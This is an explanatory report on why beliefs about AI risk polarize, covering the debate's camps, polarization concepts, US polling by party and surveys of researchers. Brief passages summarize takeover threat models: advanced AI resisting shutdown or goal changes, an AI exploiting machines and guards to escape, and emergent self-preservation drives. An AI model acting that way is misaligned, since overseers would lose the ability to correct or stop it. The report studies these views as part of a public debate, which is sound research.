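# Why beliefs about AI risk polarize and how opposing camps come to pathologize each other

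## The camps in the AI risk debate and what polarization means

The debate over AI risk concerns how much harm artificial intelligence (AI) could do, which harms deserve attention first, and what governments and companies should do about them. Researchers have argued over these questions for decades, but the dispute reached a wide public in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological dangers, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts that researchers who work on AI's harms to society criticized the letter for focusing on speculative dangers and passing over damage the industry was already doing.

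Disputes of this kind can polarize people, but political scientists use "polarization" for several changes. People may move apart in their beliefs or come to dislike each other, and either can happen without the other.

### The main positions

One group warns of catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers most or all of humanity. (Many writers on both sides of the debate use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025).) The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, holds a strong form of this view. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI progress will not stop at human ability, because computers run faster than brains and are easier to enlarge. It also argues that a system able to finish long, difficult projects must keep pursuing its goals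 despite obstacles, including attempts to switch it off or change those goals. Developers cannot reliably choose the goals, it says, because a network's inner workings develop through training and are not designed part by part. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively and soon. Others who share the worry give lower figures. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has at different times estimated the risk at 10 per cent within 20 years and at more than 50 per cent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while keeping current, safe applications available.

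Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that holds this view, but the best-known statement of it is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). He argues that economic growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations are starting to shrink and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth. Free markets, in his view, spread the gains through lower prices and higher wages. He also argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease and car crashes, so people would die because of delay. He calls deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been blocked, "a form of murder".

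AI ethics researchers study the harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. AI safety researchers focus mainly on loss of control and catastrophe. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) says that safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social systems that encode and spread old inequalities. Ethics researchers therefore ask whose values and interests a system serves, and they look for remedies in law, institutions and the participation of the people affected.

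Others see AI as a normal technology. The phrase comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They mean that AI is normal in the way electricity and the internet are, and they expect its effects to be profound. In a later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, which requires new products and changes in habits, organizations and laws. Each of these steps takes time and gives society a chance to intervene, even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. In May 2026, in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they accepted that criminals and hostile states could misuse AI, but argued for resilience, meaning defences spread across society, over government limits on what companies may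 release.

Much of the opposition to AI outside these circles has no manifesto. Workers fear for their jobs and wages. Illustrators, writers and musicians object when companies train AI on their work without consent or payment, and people who live near planned data centres object to the centres' demand for power, water and land. None of these complaints depends on a forecast about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly everything. The normal-technology essay does not answer them either. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that the essay's argument does not extend to laws on labour displacement or environmental impact.

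### Why the positions do not form one line

The camps in the AI risk debate line up differently on different questions, so they can't be ranked simply from most to least afraid. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares MIRI's text, Andreessen's manifesto and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a centre of critical work on AI. Only MIRI emphasizes the danger of extinction, a fear that Andreessen and DAIR both set aside. But Andreessen and DAIR disagree sharply on policy. Andreessen treats regulation as an obstacle to progress, whereas DAIR wants communities to direct research and to be free to refuse harmful systems. MIRI and Andreessen hold similar views on how powerful AI will become, since both expect machines that improve rapidly, though MIRI dreads this and Andreessen celebrates it. The comparison uses a single text per camp,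 so it describes manifestos better than it describes the people who loosely agree with them.

The normal-technology view is not a midpoint either. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many readers have looked for a compromise between their essay and *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence. They think the search is mostly futile because the two rest on different accounts of how technology changes society. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will look much like 2025. The team sees the lack of a detailed forecast as a gap in the normal-technology theory. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such forecasting makes sense only to someone who already shares the *AI 2027* worldview.

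Bristow and colleagues add more groups, including open-source developers, security professionals and regulators. They also add more questions that divide the groups, such as whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic. In 2024, they noted that people on both the political left and right believed in uncontrollable AI, while others on both sides doubted it.

Safety and ethics researchers are nonetheless separated in at least one respect, their choice of co-authors. Roytburg and Miller mapped who wrote with whom on 6,442 safety or ethics papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields. But they classified authors by counting keywords, and about half of those with two or more papers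 (2,328 of 4,564) used vocabulary from both fields. Researchers in two fields can also seldom write papers together without being hostile or polarized, as is the case with chemists and historians.

### Belief polarization, affective polarization and sorting

Belief polarization means that groups' opinions on a question move apart or gather at opposite extremes. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the opposing group, however far apart the two groups' opinions are. Sorting means that opinions come to line up with group membership, even if the overall spread of opinion does not change.

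An invented town of 200 adults, half in Party A and half in Party B, shows the difference. Each adult states a level of worry about AI from 0 to 10 and rates the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). At the start, 100 people answer 3 and 100 answer 7, with both answers equally common in each party. Sorting occurs if this changes so that 80 of Party A's members answer 7 and 80 of Party B's members answer 3. The parties' averages are then 2.4 points apart, but 100 people still give each answer and the town's average is still 5. The other rows of the table each show a different single change from the same starting point.

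| | Party A's average worry | Party B's average worry | Town's average | Answers across the town | Rating of the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100 at 3, 100 at 7 | 50 |
| Sorting | 6.2 | 3.8 | 5 | 100 at 3, 100 at 7 | 50 |
| Belief polarization | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100 at 1, 100 at 9 | 50 |
| Affective polarization | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100 at 3, 100 at 7 | 30 |

Real cases combine rows of the table, and a survey that reports only party averages can mislead. The gap between the parties may widen because people have become more extreme, or only because more people now hold the view common in their party, having changed either their minds about AI or their party.

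### How researchers measure dislike

Some political scientists argue that American voters' opinions have grown more extreme, while others argue that most voters remain near the centre and have only sorted themselves into the party that matches their views. In *Affect, Not Ideology*, Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes (2012) proposed measuring how partisans feel about each other instead.

Their main instrument was the feeling thermometer, a question in the American National Election Studies that asks respondents to rate a group from 0 to 100, where 0 is cold, 100 is warm and 50 is neither. Ratings of one's own party stayed around 70 for three decades. Ratings of the other party fell by about 15 points after 1988, to just above 30 in 2008. That year Republicans rated gay men and lesbians at 42 and Democrats rated big business at 51, so each party's supporters felt colder towards the other party than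 towards groups they might have had political reasons to dislike. *The Group Theory of Parties* reports ratings of the other party on the same scale over a longer period. They were 48 in the mid-1970s and still near 30 in 2016.

Ratings depend on exactly what people are asked to rate. When the survey covered both the parties and their supporters, in 1980 and 1982, respondents rated the other party's supporters about five points warmer than the party itself. Respondents might likewise give "the AI industry" a colder thermometer rating than the people who work in it.

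Surveys measure social distance by asking how close a person would let a member of the other group come. In 1960, only 5 per cent of Republicans and 4 per cent of Democrats said they would be displeased if a child married a supporter of the other party. In 2008, 27 per cent of Republicans and 20 per cent of Democrats said they would be somewhat or very upset, and in 2010, 49 and 33 per cent respectively said they would be unhappy. The wording changed between surveys, and the 1960 interviews were in person while the later surveys ran online, so Iyengar and colleagues concede that the true rise may be somewhat smaller. Negative stereotypes also became more common, with the share of American partisans who called the other party's supporters selfish rising from 21 per cent in 1960 to 47 per cent in 2008.

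Iyengar and colleagues used surveys from 1988 and 2004 to test whether partisan dislike grew because policy disagreement grew. They compared respondents' policy views with the gap between their ratings of the two parties. Economic views had a moderate effect. Moving from the least to the most partisan economic position widened the gap by 12 to 20 points, roughly the difference between a weak and a strong party supporter. Views on abortion, gay rights and gender equality had no detectable effect. Ratings of "liberals" and "conservatives" also stayed fairly level over the decades in which ratings of the parties sank, which is hard to explain if ideology was driving the dislike.

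Their explanation is that a party is a social identity. In psychology experiments, people favour their own group even when the grouping is trivial, such as a shared tendency to overestimate the number of dots on a screen. Anything that makes membership more prominent can then deepen dislike without changing anyone's opinions. Election campaigns seem to have this effect. During the 2008 campaign, the gap between partisans' feelings about the two parties widened, and the effect was about twice as large in closely contested states. Mason (2015) likewise describes an electorate that may agree on many things and still cannot get along.

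Principle may still explain some of this dislike, however. The test used respondents' own policy views, but people may dislike opponents for views they wrongly attribute to them, perhaps because they assume that ordinary supporters are as extreme as party leaders. And all these numbers describe American parties, to which many people form lasting attachments early in life, whereas most people belong to no AI camp. The measures could carry over to the AI debate, but the findings are at best a guide to what to look for there.

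### Pathologizing and its neighbours

Pathologizing an opponent means explaining their belief by a defect, such as illness, delusion or cult membership, instead of answering their reasons. It is a move in an argument, unlike dislike, which can stay private.

Criticizing an argument, even harshly, differs from pathologizing an opponent because the critic still deals with the reasons. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out the premises of Andreessen and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, side by side. Either man may be wrong, but each gives an argument the other can answer. Andreessen objects that claims about extinction are not testable. Yudkowsky describes a route to disaster in which developers train an AI on computers connected to the internet, and the AI exploits weaknesses in both the machines and the people guarding them.

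Pointing out a conflict of interest is different again, because it implies no disorder of the mind and outsiders can check it against funding and shareholdings. Bristow and colleagues say that talk of extinction can serve AI companies by making their products sound powerful, attracting investors, and drawing regulators' attention away from copyright and surveillance. Investors in AI have an equally clear interest in light regulation. A proven conflict is a good reason to scrutinize someone's testimony, but it does not show that the testimony is false. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) counts financial interests among the causes of the split between ethics and safety but calls it simplistic to treat them as the only one.

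A single text can mix these moves. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, a 2023 *Economist* article, Henry Farrell called accelerationists and people who fear superhuman AI warring "cults". A reader complained in a comment that remarks about Yudkowsky's lack of formal schooling and his Harry Potter fan fiction had no bearing on whether his ideas were valid. But Farrell also argued that the quarrel crowds out practical questions about communities, transparency and power, and readers can assess that claim without deciding whether either camp is a cult.

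Psychological explanations are sometimes correct, since people do hold beliefs because of illness or group pressure. But explaining how someone came to a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, and people who pathologize their opponents skip that question.

Disagreement about AI risk probably leads people to pathologize their opponents in several steps. People gather in groups that worry about different things and trust different sources. Once a view on AI marks someone as a member of a group, that person has a motive for identity-protective reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to keep the beliefs that maintain their standing in the group. The same news can then push groups apart. Parties, campaigns and donors take up the issue and send party cues, signals that a party or its leader holds a position. Supporters may adopt that position, which increases sorting. Most people also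 lean towards naive realism, the assumption that they see the world as it is, so it seems like common sense that an opponent who has the same facts and still disagrees must be uninformed, irrational or biased. Online forums reward contemptuous versions of this diagnosis and deliver them to the people they describe, who form a meta-perception, a belief about what the other group thinks of them, and answer in kind. That hardens the groups, and the cycle can begin again. Much of the evidence for these steps comes from climate change, vaccines and party politics, and a step that occurs there may be weak or absent in the dispute over AI.

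## Which groups in the public worry about AI, and how that has changed

In 2023, American liberals and conservatives were about equally worried that AI might end humanity. By September 2026, liberals were far more worried than conservatives. Among other surveys from the same years, some show the parties moving apart on AI and others show hardly any difference between them, depending on when and what the pollsters asked.

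### Worry about human extinction

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are, if at all, that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Conservatives went from 3 points more worried than liberals to 17 points less worried, almost entirely because concern rose among liberals. In a poll of about 2,000 people, the 3-point difference in 2023 could easily be sampling error, but the 19-point rise among liberals could not.

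Worry rose in one group and held steady in the other, so Americans as a whole probably became more worried. In the invented town, by contrast, sorting left the average unchanged.

Concern fell for nearly two years before this rise. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults the question, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43 per cent in a November survey of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023), 39 per cent in a YouGov (2024) survey and 37 per cent in a YouGov survey in March 2025. YouGov did not find it rising again until the middle of 2025. Most of the increase among liberals therefore probably came after March 2025, and conservatives may have become less concerned for a while before returning to roughly their 2023 level.

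Worry about extinction from AI often ranks low among people's political priorities. In a second poll in April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, in which 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. People also tend to worry more about human misuse of AI than about AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm on their own.

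### How the parties have moved

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The first survey had 10,260 respondents, according to the research group AI Impacts. Pew's 2023 survey had 11,201, and its June 2025 survey had 5,023.

Republicans were at first more concerned about AI than Democrats, but by 2025 the two parties were about equally concerned. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from about 59 per cent in 2023 to 50 per cent in 2025.

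On this question Republicans' views shifted more than Democrats', whereas on extinction nearly all the change was among liberals. The two shifts may have happened in sequence, with Republicans growing calmer up to mid-2025 and liberals growing more alarmed after that. But the questions differ, and a person can feel uneasy about AI in daily life without expecting it to kill anyone.

In 2026, Democrats have been more worried than Republicans on most measures. A YouGov survey of 2,177 adult citizens in February and March found that 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, though the question did not specifically mention AI. In mid-September, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits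 from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) surveyed 2,140 adults later that month. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans in that survey thought AI was developing too fast.

In a September Politico poll, reported in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split over whether to accept slower progress, and perhaps fall behind other countries, to reduce that risk. Many, especially Donald Trump's voters, prioritized keeping a lead over countries such as China. Ortutay and Sanders likewise found that Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competition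 with China, while Democrats cared more about the environment.

Trust in AI companies has also divided along party lines. In 2024, 60 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the figures were 53 and 65 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The national figure was 59 per cent both times, so the change was close to pure sorting, in which Democrats came to make up a larger share of the distrustful but overall distrust did not grow.

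Republicans and Democrats switched places over the same period on confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. The share with little or no confidence fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats. The White House changed hands between the two surveys, and people usually trust a government more when their own party runs it, so the switch may have little to do with AI. Republicans were already the more trusting party by March 2025, two months after Trump took office. Anderson and Bishop put trust in the United States to regulate AI at 54 per cent among Republicans and 36 per cent among Democrats that month.

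The partisan gap in opinion differs between AI companies. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of the best-known firms in the United States. Axios reports that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point in 2026, although it had angered the Trump administration that year by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The two results suggest that partisans were judging individual firms as well as the industry.

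### Evidence of agreement between the parties

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, conclude that AI is not a polarized issue. They surveyed 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin-Madison in October 2025, asking how risky AI would be for society. One of the two highest risk ratings was chosen by 48.7 per cent of Democrats, 49.5 per cent of independents and 47.0 per cent of Republicans. These differences are well within sampling error.

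Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* describes a smaller study for the website Clearer Thinking that reached a similar result that same month. The 403 participants rated their concern about 16 issues, from deepfakes to the possible suffering of AI systems, on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers averaged each person's ratings and used a regression to estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Political leaning had no statistically significant effect on overall concern.

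The regression included three overlapping measures of politics (general, fiscal and social). Their effects are hard to separate, so each can look unimportant even if politics as a whole matters. But the study's simpler comparisons support the same conclusion. Conservatism correlated with only two of the 16 concerns. Conservatives worried slightly less about inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16). Even the correlation for inequality corresponds to only about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

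Most Democrats and most Republicans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, though the gap between the parties is large. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans held this view. Only 8 per cent of Democrats and 9 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too much. The gap comes mainly from the 31 per cent of Republicans, compared with 12 per cent of Democrats, who thought the current amount was about right. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, about three in four Trump voters wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies, and only 13 per cent wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI.

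Support for regulation does not seem to depend on fear of catastrophe. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a study by the consultancy Engagious of how people respond to arguments about AI, found that respondents backed six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk.

Opposition to new data centres has grown in both parties. In February and March 2026, 57 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans opposed new data centres in their area. By the summer, 69 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans did. Republicans moved slightly more, which narrowed the gap. The Annenberg researchers interviewed 1,241 people both times, and opposition within this group rose by 12.5 points, so the increase came from people changing their minds, not from a different mix of respondents.

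Neither party has yet persuaded the public that it has the better AI policy. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

### Why the surveys give different answers

Timing accounts for some of the conflict among these results. Pew found the parties about equally worried in June 2025, and the Wisconsin and Clearer Thinking studies both date from October 2025. The widest gaps in worry come from September 2026. All these results could be accurate if most of the gap opened between those last two dates, and the 9-point gap YouGov found in early 2026 is consistent with that.

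Timing cannot fully explain the partisan gaps, because they vary widely within a single survey. In the Annenberg survey of summer 2026, the parties were 22 points apart on regulation but only 5 points apart on whether AI would be bad for the country (41 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans thought it would). People may share a worry and still disagree about whether the government has responded adequately, especially when one party is running it.

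The wording of a question also affects how many people seem to fear extinction. In August 2023, 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to a radio station's report (WIOD's *Poll*, 2023). In September 2026, Quinnipiac found 73 per cent concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But only 27 per cent of the voters in Jain's survey thought extinction likely. Many people evidently think AI could destroy humanity but don't expect it to. "Concerned" is vaguer still, because one respondent may be judging how probable the outcome is and another how terrible it would be.

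The gap between Democrats and Republicans on AI widens when a question names politicians. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans agreed that the government was doing too little about AI. The survey also asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job of regulating AI had she been president instead of Trump. On that question, which mostly measures what people think of Harris and Trump, 73 per cent of Democrats said better and 68 per cent of Republicans said worse.

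Polls that compare parties are likely to show a smaller gap in worry about AI than polls that compare ideologies, because both parties contain moderates. Suppose that 61 per cent of liberals, 50 per cent of moderates and 44 per cent of conservatives are worried. Suppose also that liberals make up 60 per cent of Democrats and conservatives 75 per cent of Republicans, with moderates making up the rest of each party. Then about 57 per cent of Democrats and 46 per cent of Republicans are worried. The same answers produce a gap of 17 points between liberals and conservatives but only 11 points between the parties. The figure for moderates and the make-up of the parties are invented for this example.

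Pollsters can get different results even from nearly identical questions. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 77 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans thought AI development was moving too fast. The Democratic figure is close to the three-quarters that AP-NORC reported in September, but the Republican figure is much higher than AP-NORC's half. Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer, as Trump argued against a slowdown. The gap may also come from how the two organizations recruit people, since YouGov surveys volunteers who joined its panel, while AP-NORC draws its sample at random from a panel designed to represent the population. Two polls are not enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

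### Age, sex, education and experience with AI

The summer 2026 Annenberg survey breaks down the same questions by party, age and use of AI, so readers can compare the three breakdowns. Each pair of numbers below gives the percentages of two groups who chose the answer on the left. Heavy users had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and non-users had not used it at all.

| Answer | Democrats / Republicans | Aged 18–29 / 65 and over | Non-users / heavy users |
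|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for the United States | 41 / 36 | 47 / 30 | 54 / 29 |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 66 / 50 | 69 / 50 | 58 / 57 |
| AI will be bad for the environment | 58 / 37 | 67 / 35 | 54 / 46 |
| AI will be bad for privacy | 74 / 65 | 72 / 64 | 68 / 69 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 / 58 | 74 / 70 | 71 / 63 |
| Opposed to new data centres nearby | 69 / 54 | 70 / 57 | 64 / 60 |

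Party matters most for views on regulation, but it is a weak guide to whether people expect AI to be bad for the country overall. Use of AI makes a much larger difference to that expectation, with a gap of 25 points between non-users and heavy users in the summer survey. The gap was only 12 points in the spring, and its exact size is uncertain because the summer survey included just 253 non-users. Heavy users are as pessimistic as non-users about jobs and privacy, so familiarity does not seem to remove every worry. The survey can't show whether using AI makes people more hopeful or whether people who dislike AI avoid it.

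These groups overlap. Younger Americans lean Democratic, so some of what looks like a party difference may be an age difference, and vice versa. Separating the two requires a regression. The Clearer Thinking study tested 12 characteristics together, including age, income, education and knowledge of AI. Only two had effects that were both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Women and people who described themselves as more spiritual were somewhat more concerned. All 12 characteristics explained 8 per cent of the variation in concern, so most of the variation was between people with the same characteristics.

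The Wisconsin survey also found a small difference between the sexes, with 51.0 per cent of women and 45.1 per cent of men choosing the two highest levels of risk to society. The difference by age was larger, with 57.4 per cent of people aged 18 to 25 choosing those levels, compared with 44.1 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Other polls give mixed results on age. Ortutay and Sanders report that people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60 about the speed of AI development, but in an earlier poll of registered voters, Fox News found that people aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say the use of AI was moving too fast. In the Harris survey, concern about jobs and wages did not rise or fall steadily with age. There, 42 per cent of Generation Z, the youngest adults, expected AI to harm people like them, compared with 33 per cent of millennials, 39 per cent of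 Generation X and 37 per cent of baby boomers.

Education has no consistent effect on worry about AI. In the Wisconsin survey, people with a four-year degree and people who had not gone beyond high school were almost equally likely to see high risk (48.1 and 48.3 per cent), but graduates were more likely to see large benefits. Graduates worry more about some harms. EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, found that 45 per cent of graduates were at least very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with 25 per cent of people who had not finished high school. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, found that people with more education were more likely to expect AI to damage human capacities and behaviour.

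People who have worked in the technology industry are about as worried as adults in general. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects*, a survey from early 2026, found that 43 per cent of them were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41 per cent of all adults. Current technology workers made up 5 per cent of the sample and former ones 11 per cent, or roughly 350 people in total. Few of them are likely to build AI systems, so the result is little evidence of what experts think, which needs separate surveys.

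Distrust of AI companies is too common to distinguish, on its own, people who worry about AI from those who don't. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Trusting a company is also different from believing its leaders' warnings. Republicans are more confident than Democrats that companies will behave responsibly. But when Engagious presented warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, liberals found the warnings fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

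### Outside the United States

Much less is known about whether AI divides voters outside the United States. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports rising worry in Britain in September 2026, after a week of public warnings about the technology. The rise could come from every party's supporters or from only some of them, so it does not show whether British opinion is dividing as American opinion has. Other countries may not follow the American pattern, which developed under two dominant parties and a president who has publicly opposed slowing AI down.

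## How AI researchers divide over catastrophic risk

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the views of two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1 per cent. Most researchers are much closer to LeCun. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median estimate was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

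These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, but researchers still rely on them. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the same question and used these figures as the human benchmark. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, when its *FAQ* on its methods appeared.

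Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University answered nearly the same question beforehand, and their mean was 50.5 per cent. They had chosen to attend, just as researchers choose whether to answer a survey. The AI Impacts survey is also disputed. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculative dangers distract people from present harms. Critics made the same complaint about the 2023 open letter. AI Impacts replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods.

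### Tool or agent

Field wanted to know which beliefs lie behind these estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 per cent) took part. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several statements concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

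Respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that humans could always turn off a misbehaving system. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People with the opposite view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, think that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement, followed by the average rating in each profession.

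| Statement | All who agreed | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
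| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers, but safety researchers answered differently. The groups differed only slightly on whether AIs will try to preserve themselves, but widely on whether humans could still turn them off. The safety researchers' averages probably come from only seven people, since each is a whole number of sevenths.

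The two views also overlap more than their names suggest. Field found groups of related beliefs, not two groups of people. The analysis linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, a threshold at which one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Since 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 43 per cent thought the risks were overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The largest standard deviation (a measure of spread) for any statement was 1.32, compared with the 2 that would have resulted if respondents had split evenly between the two ends of the scale.

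### Whether the other side is ignorant

Field also asked respondents how well they knew some terms from AI safety and from machine learning. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would share certain subgoals, such as preserving themselves. Only 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with the safety terms. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than humans, 15 per cent thought we could always turn a misbehaving system off, compared with 41 per cent of the other respondents.

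But the most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, especially its harder concepts, so each side can find a correlation that makes its opponents look ignorant. Field emphasizes the correlation with familiarity with safety terms, and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

Neither correlation shows that ignorance causes anyone's view. Worry may lead to knowledge, because people who fear a catastrophe have a reason to read about it. A person's job can also produce both the worry and the knowledge. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship in AI safety, where people are likely to learn the vocabulary and to be worried already. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, and seven such people in a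 small sample could account for much of it. Some of them may have come from fields that teach less machine learning, which would help explain the other correlation. People can also know the idea without knowing the term, since half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge although most did not know the name for the theory.

Field's survey also included an experiment that comes closer to testing cause. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages. Three warned of dangers from advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the news article. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily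 have missed a modest effect. Even if ignorance is the problem, a few minutes of reading would do little to correct it.

### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in forecasting competitions, estimated the risks from various threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not absorbed the arguments for worry, while others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

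The institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the 22 participants, who were chosen because they disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended them, as did others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

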